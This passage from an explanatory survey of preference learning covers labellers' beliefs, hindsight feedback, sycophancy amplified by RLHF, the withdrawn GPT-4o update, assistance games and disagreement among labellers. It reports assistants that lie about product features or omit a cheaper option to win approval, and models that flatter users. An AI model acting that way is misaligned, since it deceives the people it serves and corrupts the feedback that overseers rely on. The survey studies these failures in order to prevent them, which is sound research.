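which is positive only if p is below one half. The labeller compares two clips that show only the first action. With β = 2, the models predict:

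| Model of the labeller | Value of risky minus safe | Probability of preferring risky |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | 1 | 88% |
| Belief-based, expecting errors 10% of the time | 0.8 | 83% |
| Belief-based, expecting errors 70% of the time | −0.4 | 31% |

If the agent errs 70% of the time, a labeller who assumes it never errs steers it towards an average return of −0.4 instead of 0. Too much pessimism also lowers the return. An agent that errs 10% of the time would earn an average of 0.8 from the risky action, but a labeller who expects it to fail will steer it away from that action.

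Training would fix the second action if the comparisons were unlimited and error-free and the policy could represent the best behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues agree that labellers should then assume the agent will act perfectly. But real agents may have too little data, too small a network or unreliable motors.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one whose labels would lead to the best trained policy, given the pairs of clips available. Their main theorem limits the damage from a different belief. If the labeller's estimate of Q is wrong by δ for one action in one situation, then

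return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ/(1 − γ).

For δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10, even if the agent keeps meeting the situation where the labeller was wrong. If that situation accounts for only 5% of the agent's discounted time, a refined bound gives 0.5. The theorem assumes single-step clips, labels without noise, a separate entry in the policy for each situation, and training that respects every label. In a neural network, one bad label can also change behaviour in other situations. The proof also assumes that the ideal belief is accurate, and an experiment in the same paper casts some doubt on that.

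### When an accurate belief is not the best one

The experiment used a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent acted at random some fraction of the time, which training couldn't change. A simulated labeller compared the agent's trajectories, assuming a level of randomness that might or might not be correct. Dandekar and colleagues then trained the agent with contrastive preference learning and measured its average return:

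| Randomness the labeller assumes | Real randomness 0 | Real 0.1 | Real 0.3 | Real 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The bold figures are the best in each column. An accurate belief produced the best agent in three of the four columns. When the real randomness was 0.1, though, a labeller who correctly believed this produced an agent with a return of 1.47, while one who wrongly assumed perfect control produced an agent with a return of 3.11.

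Returns also didn't fall steadily as the labeller's belief moved away from the truth. Assuming 0.1 was worse than assuming 0 in every column, even where 0.1 was closer to the real value. The results support the conclusion that assuming perfection can hurt a clumsy agent. At high levels of randomness, the agent learned to walk too close to the cliffs. But the results come from a single small grid, and they don't support a general rule that more accurate beliefs produce better agents.

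### Do real labellers take the agent's ability into account?

Dandekar and colleagues showed people pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Both cars in a pair drove legally along the same route, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. In one pair, a car overtook a slow vehicle while the other stayed behind it. Each person judged 15 such pairs. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

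People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

These figures come from a selected part of the data. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the researchers then removed eight at random to leave 46 in each group. Because they regard low confidence as a common sign of inattention, they averaged only the answers each person gave with extremely high confidence. But if the crash video also changed which answers people felt sure about, this filter would have kept different kinds of answers in each group.

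The crash video could also have made people more cautious by reminding them what accidents look like, without changing their view of this car. The researchers checked for a change in belief by asking participants which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4 rated the replies for safety concerns, and the crash group's replies showed less trust in the car. This makes a change in belief more plausible, but doesn't rule out the other explanation. The instructions also presented the answers as a way to improve the car, which may have made people think more about its abilities than ordinary labellers would.

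Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limits and regularly showing them how its current version behaves. Labellers would then at least base their forecasts on the agent they are teaching.

### Waiting for the outcome

Labellers wouldn't have to predict an interaction's consequences if they could judge the interaction after seeing them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls a judgement made straight after the interaction "foresight feedback" and one made after the outcome "hindsight feedback".

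Their mathematics gives the person an explicit internal state z, which can include beliefs, emotions and attention. The person's actions depend on z, and each new observation updates it. Let U(s, z) be the benefit the person can expect if the world is really in state s and they act on z. The two values are

foresight value = average of U(s, z) over what the person believes about s,

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over what a separate world model predicts about s.

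A chatbot changes z by talking to the person. If it falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects to be happy with it, and the foresight value rises. The lie doesn't improve the hindsight value, because the conversation isn't an input to the world model. What the customer does still depends on z, so a lie that leads to a bad purchase lowers the hindsight value. This problem concerns an outcome that hasn't happened yet, unlike the hidden installation errors in the previous section.

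In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the customer buys and how the purchase turns out, and an evaluator then compares the interactions. Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model, so no people supplied the training labels, while smaller Llama models learned to be shop assistants. To check the larger model's judgments, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios. Its preference matched the majority's in all ten, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

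The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something without the required feature, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. In one simulation, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

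Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants by having 200 people each shop with one of them. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and those who had bought something could then return it.

| Measure | RLHF with immediate feedback | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
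| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Regret here means that a buyer chose to return the item, not a shortfall from the best decision. The ratings in the first row barely differ, so a developer who collected feedback at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served customers much better.

Training on the AI judge's hindsight labels produced an assistant that real people were happier with once they knew the outcome. But both assistants learned from the AI judge, so the study doesn't show how much harm real people's immediate feedback would do.

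### When the simulated outcomes are wrong

Hindsight has to look far enough ahead. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the remaining difference in return between two options is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit falls from 9 at N = 0 to about 1.1 at N = 20 and 0.13 at N = 40. These figures apply if the evaluator sees what would really happen, but a simulator can also be wrong about the steps it shows.

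Liang and colleagues argue that such errors do limited harm because they don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant has no incentive to distort the forecast. To support this, they replaced the large world model with the assistant's own smaller model. In the PPO experiment, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But the outcome in this test was fairly easy to simulate, since it depended mainly on whether an item had the feature the customer asked for. It is much harder to simulate whether a course will lead to a better career.

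The argument also overlooks the assistant's influence on what people do. Suppose a simulator predicts that a cheap laptop will satisfy 80% of buyers when the true figure is 50%, and correctly predicts 70% for a more expensive one. The assistant can't improve the simulated result of buying a laptop by praising it, but it can earn better feedback by steering customers to the cheap one, and exaggeration may help it do that. A consistent error in the simulator therefore has the same effect as a consistent error in a labeller's forecast.

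The evaluator may also see too little of the outcome. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight says that only a $950 model has them, although a $770 model does too. The customer buys the $950 model, finds that its racks adjust, and never learns about the cheaper one, so nothing seems wrong, although the purchase has a true utility of 0.81 (770/950) by the study's formula. The researchers also tried giving the evaluator full information about all the options, which would expose the omission, but real customers rarely have that information.

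Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as world models do. This seems reasonable where developers can check predictions against real outcomes, such as product returns. When a decision's effects take years to appear, developers may have to trust the simulator much as they would have trusted the labeller.

### Teaching labellers to fit the model

Developers can also keep the algorithm and change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a delivery game like the one described above to try to bring labellers' choices closer to either partial return or regret. The first row of the table is a proof of concept, because displaying the scores requires the reward that developers are trying to learn.

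| What the researchers did | People per group | Aiming for partial return | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's score | 39 to 43 | Closer fit | Closer fit |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Closer fit | Closer fit |
| Taught it in one game, then tested people in another | 10 | Closer fit | No meaningful change |
| Changed the question | 9 | Slightly closer fit | No significant change |

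The new questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The control group was asked which path it preferred. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up instead made their choices fit regret significantly better, so the effect of a question's wording is hard to predict.

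The failure to carry regret over to a new game may be due to fatigue, since participants reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because regret already matched untrained people's choices in the new game better than partial return matched the choices of people trained on it.

Labels that fit the assumed rule more closely don't always lead to a better reward. When people were trained to judge by partial return, the algorithm recovered a good reward from their labels less often than from untrained people's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of partial return. Labellers can follow the assumed rule and still leave out information the algorithm needs. They suggest collecting both kinds of label, because labels based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and labels based on regret show that buying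 the ticket was a mistake.

They stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not what people want. Their experiments can't fully test this, because participants learned the game's rewards from the researchers instead of bringing their own goals. The two may be harder to separate for a chatbot, because a labeller who is taught what counts as a good answer may come to want different things from the chatbot.

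Dandekar and colleagues say that showing labellers a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour calibrates their beliefs, while hiding its failures to get the labels a developer wants manipulates them. By this standard, either of the study's own videos could mislead labellers if the car usually drives differently.

In their grid experiment, the agent with a randomness of 0.1 did better when its labeller wrongly believed it was perfect, so a developer might be tempted to mislead labellers. The developer could instead tell labellers that the agent makes mistakes and ask which path would be better if it made none. People may find it hard to set aside what they know, but they wouldn't have to believe anything false to answer.

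## Goals, and how approval differs from them

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "My flight leaves at 10:00, so I'll take the 8:50 train to the airport. That should work, right?" The train takes 35 minutes, and the airline stops accepting bags at 9:15. The user's goal is to catch the flight, and their instruction is to confirm the plan. Their approval is the rating they would give the answer when they read it. "Yes, that works" follows the instruction in its most obvious sense and will probably get a thumbs up. "No, take the 8:10" serves the goal, but the user also learns that they made a mistake.

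Approval differs from the goal here partly because the user has a false belief about the plan. Hindsight feedback, which collects the rating after the trip, would correct for that. But as the first section noted, even a labeller who knows the timetable may prefer the more supportive answer, and that labeller has no false belief for an algorithm to model.

Agreement is often right. If the train arrived in time, "yes" would be the best answer, and someone who has just missed a flight may want sympathy more than a timetable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. An algorithm that treats approval as the goal will produce sycophancy wherever people rate such agreement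 above the correction.

### How training enlarges a preference for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. For a pair with one response of each kind, let P be the probability that labellers prefer the one that agrees. The direction of the bias depends on the average of

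log[P / (1 − P)]

over all such mixed pairs, weighted by how often the starting policy produces them. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and comparisons are unlimited, the reward model reproduces these log-odds exactly. The average is then also the gap between the mean reward for agreeing and the mean reward for correcting. The reward model has learned accurately what labellers chose, and has inherited their bias by doing so.

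RLHF then multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/λ), as an earlier section derived. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/λ) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. It follows that

odds of agreeing after training = (m₁/m₀) × odds of agreeing before training.

Suppose labellers prefer agreement 62% of the time in every mixed pair, which makes the reward gap 0.5, and the starting policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. The result depends heavily on the KL coefficient:

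| KL coefficient λ | Factor m₁/m₀ | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

A mild preference among labellers can thus become near-constant agreement. The result also depends on the starting policy. If it agreed 0.1% of the time, training with λ = 0.25 would raise this to only 0.7%, so a model that already gives the right answer reliably has some protection.

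The average reward gap can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative because the absurd responses lose so badly. With a very large λ, training would slightly reduce agreement. With λ = 1, it would raise agreement from 20% to 25%, and with λ = 0.1, to 93%, because a smaller λ means stronger optimization, which favours the plausible agreeing responses and nearly eliminates the absurd ones. The reverse can also happen if a few corrections have exceptionally high rewards. The average gap is therefore a reliable guide only when optimization is weak.

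The analysis assumes an ideal reward model and exact optimization. If labellers' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, a large enough bias still produces a reward gap in the same direction, but a small one may not.

To see how common such gaps are, the paper took factual questions, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and added either a user's wrong guess or an "Are you sure?" after the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses received the higher average reward.

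The gap also predicted how optimization would affect sycophancy. The researchers sampled several responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses made the selected answer sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The reward models were small, with up to about 7 billion parameters, and some of the gap may reflect a preference for the style that one instruction produced. But on most prompts the gap favoured correction, so these reward models did not contain a general rule that agreement is good.

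The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

max(0, λ log(m₁/m₀)).

In the example above, this equals the labellers' bias of 0.5 for every λ in the table. Training on the penalized reward leads to the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. Agreement stays at 20% in the example because the penalty removes only the increase that training would have added.

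The paper did not test this correction, though it cites earlier work in which penalizing agreement reduced sycophancy. The penalty needs a detector that recognizes agreement, including agreement through selective framing, and training may produce responses that the detector misses. The penalty must also apply only when the user is wrong. A developer can check this for the train timetable, but for a contested moral or medical question, deciding when to apply the penalty may be as hard as judging the answer.

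### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, mentioned in the section on AI feedback, made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

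OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

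Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than agreement, while the ratings score agreement 0.5 higher. A weighted average of the two is higher for correction when the ratings have less than 37.5% of the weight, and higher for agreement when they have more. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which response training rewards. OpenAI has not published the real weights or gaps, so this example shows only that its explanation is coherent.

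Testing before the release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial could hardly have corrected the training signal, because both relied on approval. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests looked good. Averages over all users can also hide a system's effects on the most susceptible ones, a problem covered in a later section.

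### Where sycophancy comes from

Later measurements complicate the idea that labellers teach models to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three preference data sets agreed with users, and whether the users' claims were valid. The grader's judgements matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test cases. In each data set the preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, but ties were the most common result:

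| Data set | Who judged | Preferred response more agreeable, minus less agreeable | Same, for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Many of the positive gaps came from valid claims, where agreeing is right, but they can still cause harm. If most users in a data set are correct, a reward model can fit the labels by learning that agreement is good, and then favor agreement with users who are wrong. The differences between the data sets also suggest that a preference for agreement depends on who judges and what they are asked, so developers could reduce it by collecting labels differently.

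Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage to see whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

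The model Tülu 3 echoed users' opinions 72% of the time before any fine-tuning, 85% after supervised fine-tuning and 92% after DPO. But DPO reduced how often the model gave up correct answers, from 51% to 45%. The smallest model's social sycophancy score rose from 41% to 77% during supervised fine-tuning and then fell slightly.

These results fit the theory better than the paper's title suggests, since the theory predicts an increase only when the reward favours agreement. But they are evidence against comparisons being the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. Imitation learning copies agreement as readily as any other behaviour, so if the people or models who wrote the demonstrations were too agreeable, the policy will be too, before anyone compares its responses. Yang and colleagues also looked for internal activity associated with sycophancy, and found that the data sets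 that produced the most of it were all used for fine-tuning. They present this as suggestive evidence, not proof of a cause.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, which Yang and colleagues used to test whether models abandon their answers, and points out that it varies the timing and strength of the user's objections together. A model's score therefore doesn't show whether timing or strength made it abandon its answer.

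AI feedback can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. Training a small model with grading instructions that emphasized these values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with instructions that suppressed them. Some randomly chosen values increased such agreement, while others reduced it. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models without further training.

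People's ratings seem to penalize an assistant that resists pressure. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and the default version got no added instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, the default version 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%.

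In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The most agreeable version had no significant advantage over the default, which was already quite agreeable. Another 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they had written, and the version they used did not significantly affect the quality of the final email.

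A developer who selected for satisfaction would have rejected the version that best withstood pressure. However, the policy discussions had no correct answers, so the participants weren't choosing a pleasant falsehood over the truth. The instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree, so a warmer assistant that corrects people just as often might receive better ratings. Naveed and Fain leave that question to future work.

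In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy can sustain itself. They model the AI as a learner that can't represent the difference between agreement and correctness. It finds the explanation that best fits the feedback on its own behaviour and acts on it. An assistant that always agrees receives mostly approval, which it interprets as evidence that it was correct, so it has no reason to change. On this account, larger rewards for honesty may fail unless the learner can also tell approval from accuracy. Describing a language model as a planner with a view of the world is a strong idealization, but the argument implies that a solution would need the learner to represent its goal separately from approval.

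### Assistance games

An assistance game models a person and an AI acting together for the person's goal, which the AI doesn't know at the start. Alan Fern and colleagues described such games in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines the game as follows.

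Chance first draws a starting situation and a goal θ from a known distribution, and only the person sees the goal. At each step the person takes an action a_H and the assistant an action a_R. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and both try to maximize

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)].

The person's policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ), can depend on the goal. The assistant's policy can depend only on what has happened so far, so the assistant has to work with a belief b, a probability for each possible goal. After each of the person's actions, Bayes' rule updates it:

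new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ).

Here π_H is the human model. It plays the same role as P(f | w, b, o) in the first section, but it covers everything the person does, including ordinary work on the task. Approval is evidence in the same way as any other action. In the airport example, a thumbs up is evidence about what the user wants, but the reward depends on whether they catch the flight.

Asking a question is then worthwhile when the assistant is uncertain enough. Suppose a user writes "Shorten this report", and the assistant assigns a 70% probability to their wanting a one-page summary and 30% to their wanting the same report with tighter wording. The right version is worth 1 to the user, the wrong one is worth −1, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1.

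| What the assistant does | Return if the user wants a summary | Return if the user wants tighter wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a summary | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Tightens the wording | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Asks, then does what the user says | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If q is the probability of the likelier goal, acting at once is worth 2q − 1, so the assistant should ask unless it is more than 95% sure. This assumes that the user always answers correctly. If the assistant gets the wrong idea from 10% of answers, asking is worth 0.7, so an assistant that is 90% sure should act at once.

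A standard reward model trained before deployment gives the policy no such incentive to ask, even if it is perfectly accurate about users on average, because it scores only a single response. The summary would score 0.4 and the tighter wording −0.4. The question would score −0.1, because it takes the user's time and its benefit comes only with the next response, which the score leaves out. The trained policy therefore writes the summary. Labellers might rate the question higher because of what they expect to follow, but the policy would then ask because labellers liked questions after similar prompts, regardless of what it could learn from this user. Training on whole conversations would restore the incentive if the final reward depends on what the user actually wanted.

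### AssistanceZero

Solving an assistance game means planning for every goal the person might have, which is possible only in very small problems. Earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each either empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes the building further from it.

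During training, the researchers sample the plan from a collection of houses, so they can calculate the true reward. They first tried PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, which learns directly from the reward without predicting what the person wants or will do. The resulting assistant built almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places wrong blocks at first, so the early rewards mainly discourage it from placing any. Even with several aids, the best PPO assistant built only 7% of the house.

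AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to estimate where different actions would lead, and the network learns from the results. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's own actions from 200 to 158. Once trained, it did just as well without the search, so extra computation while playing doesn't explain its advantage.

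Modeling the person needed as much attention as designing the algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, including some built from recordings of five people over 18 sessions. The table shows four of them. Prediction error measures how badly each model predicted people's actions when they built alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
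| Reward maximizer trained with PPO (close to the Boltzmann rule) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximizer trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloning combined with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximizers worked much too fast, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other human models. The cloned model predicted single actions best but worked too slowly, probably because its errors compounded. piKL searches for actions that earn a high reward but stay close to what the cloned model would do, and it came close to people on both measures. For a task like this, it seems the human model should include both a person's planning and their habits.

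Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the assistance game with two kinds of imitation, with piKL simulating the person. One assistant imitated people building alone, much as a code-completion tool does. The other was also fine-tuned on recordings of an expert human assistant. These two assistants built 2% and 3% of the house and saved the person 4 or 5 actions out of 245. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and saved about 65 actions.

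Sixteen people also tried AssistanceZero. After a practice round, each built the same house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the remaining wrong blocks.

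The study had no full RLHF baseline, because the researchers considered it too hard to judge actions such as a step to the left in isolation. Its results therefore support assistance games over imitation and PPO on the same task, but don't show whether they outperform RLHF. The study also didn't test whether the assistant would ask a question, because it could only move, place blocks and break them. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots by training them with language models that simulate users with hidden goals, an idea that a later section examines.

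### Wrong priors, and people who do or don't teach

Assistance games still need a human model, and the Minecraft results show how much depends on it. They also need a prior, which is the set of initial probabilities the assistant gives to the possible goals. Suppose the assistant that shortens reports begins 98% sure that users want a summary, when only half of them do. It expects a return of 0.96 from writing the summary and 0.9 from asking, so it never asks. Its actual average return is 0, while asking would have returned 0.9. The assistant asks because it is uncertain, so false certainty removes its incentive to ask when a question would help most. In the Minecraft study, the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the prior was probably close to correct.

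In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show that a wrong prior can even leave a person unable to correct the assistant. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

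A literal robot assumes that the person acts as they would if they were building alone. Someone who wants the first shape would always place a block at the side, and someone who wants the second would do so half the time. If the robot's prior for the first shape is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

b / [b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b/(1 + b).

For b = 20% this is only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot takes this as proof that they want the second shape and completes it. Whenever the prior for the first shape is below one third, nothing the person can do leads to the first shape.

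Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a pragmatic robot, which assumes that the person acts pedagogically, choosing actions partly to inform the robot. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the second shape would put a block on top, because that removes all doubt. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape. It responds correctly whatever its prior, as long as the prior gave that shape some probability. They call this robot corrigible because the person can always redirect it.

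The obvious objection is that people may not teach. Someone who wants the second shape and acts literally will put a block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will misread it. If 20% of people really want the first shape, as the robot assumes, the average returns are:

| | Person acts literally | Person acts pedagogically |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

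The robot therefore loses 0.4 points on average by reading meaning into actions that have none. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. The example partly supports their claim. If the robot keeps its prior of 20% but more than a third of people want the first shape, the pragmatic robot does better even with people who act literally. Its advantage is greatest when the prior is badly wrong, but it is a worse choice when the prior is right and people don't teach.

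Their result covers games in which the person can signal every goal without giving up any reward, and they checked it by calculation, not with human participants. It also assumes that the person responds to very small differences in value. When the prior strongly favours the wrong shape, the benefit of signalling shrinks exponentially as the person expects the robot to choose its best option more reliably, and real people might not notice such a small benefit. If the shape the person wants isn't on the robot's list, no placement of a block can signal it.

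## States that differ between people and change over time

In an assistance game, the person has one goal, drawn at the start and fixed until the end. Real training data come from many labellers who want different things and whose judgements may shift from one minute to the next. The AI system can also change what people believe and want, so it can improve its score by changing the people who give it.

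### Pooling people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, the criterion they applied or a lapse of attention. The value of response y in hidden context z is v(y, z). The labeller's choice depends on z, but the reward model has to give y a single score, so it has to combine the values from all the contexts.

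Suppose 60% of labellers value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Everyone always picks the response they value more, so there is no choice noise. A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in A's favour. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a policy that starts out giving both responses equally often ends up giving A about 98% of the time. But the average values are

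A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6,

B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users and very costly for the few who need the money.

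Comparing averages assumes that a point of value to one person is worth the same as a point to another. The votes provide no evidence for this. If B were worth only 0.1 to the minority, everyone would vote as before, but B's average would be 0.04 and A would be the better response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. A developer who wants to account for strength of preference needs other evidence and has to decide how to put different people's preferences on one scale. Giving more weight to strong preferences also risks letting the people with the most extreme preferences control the outcome.

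Choice noise can reverse the result. If everyone followed the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1, the majority would pick A 73% of the time and the minority almost never would, so A's share would fall to 44% and B would win. Under this rule, strength of preference affects the vote, but real labellers' noise may not follow it.

With more than two responses, the pooled reward ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others. The reason is that the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted wins of each response a match its actual wins:

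Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a over b), summed over all responses b.

The left-hand side increases with r(a), so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. This result assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Under Borda count, a third response can change which of two others ranks higher. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward, although most labellers prefer A to B. Without C, A would have come first. The majority could make A come first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

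Pooling does less harm when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, because the pooled ranking then generally matches the ranking by average value. The college example doesn't meet this condition, because the variation is much larger for information about grants than for other content.

### Finding out where people differ

A single score can't show that labellers disagree. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of possible values instead. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

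P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training picks the means and spreads that make the labels most probable. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values.

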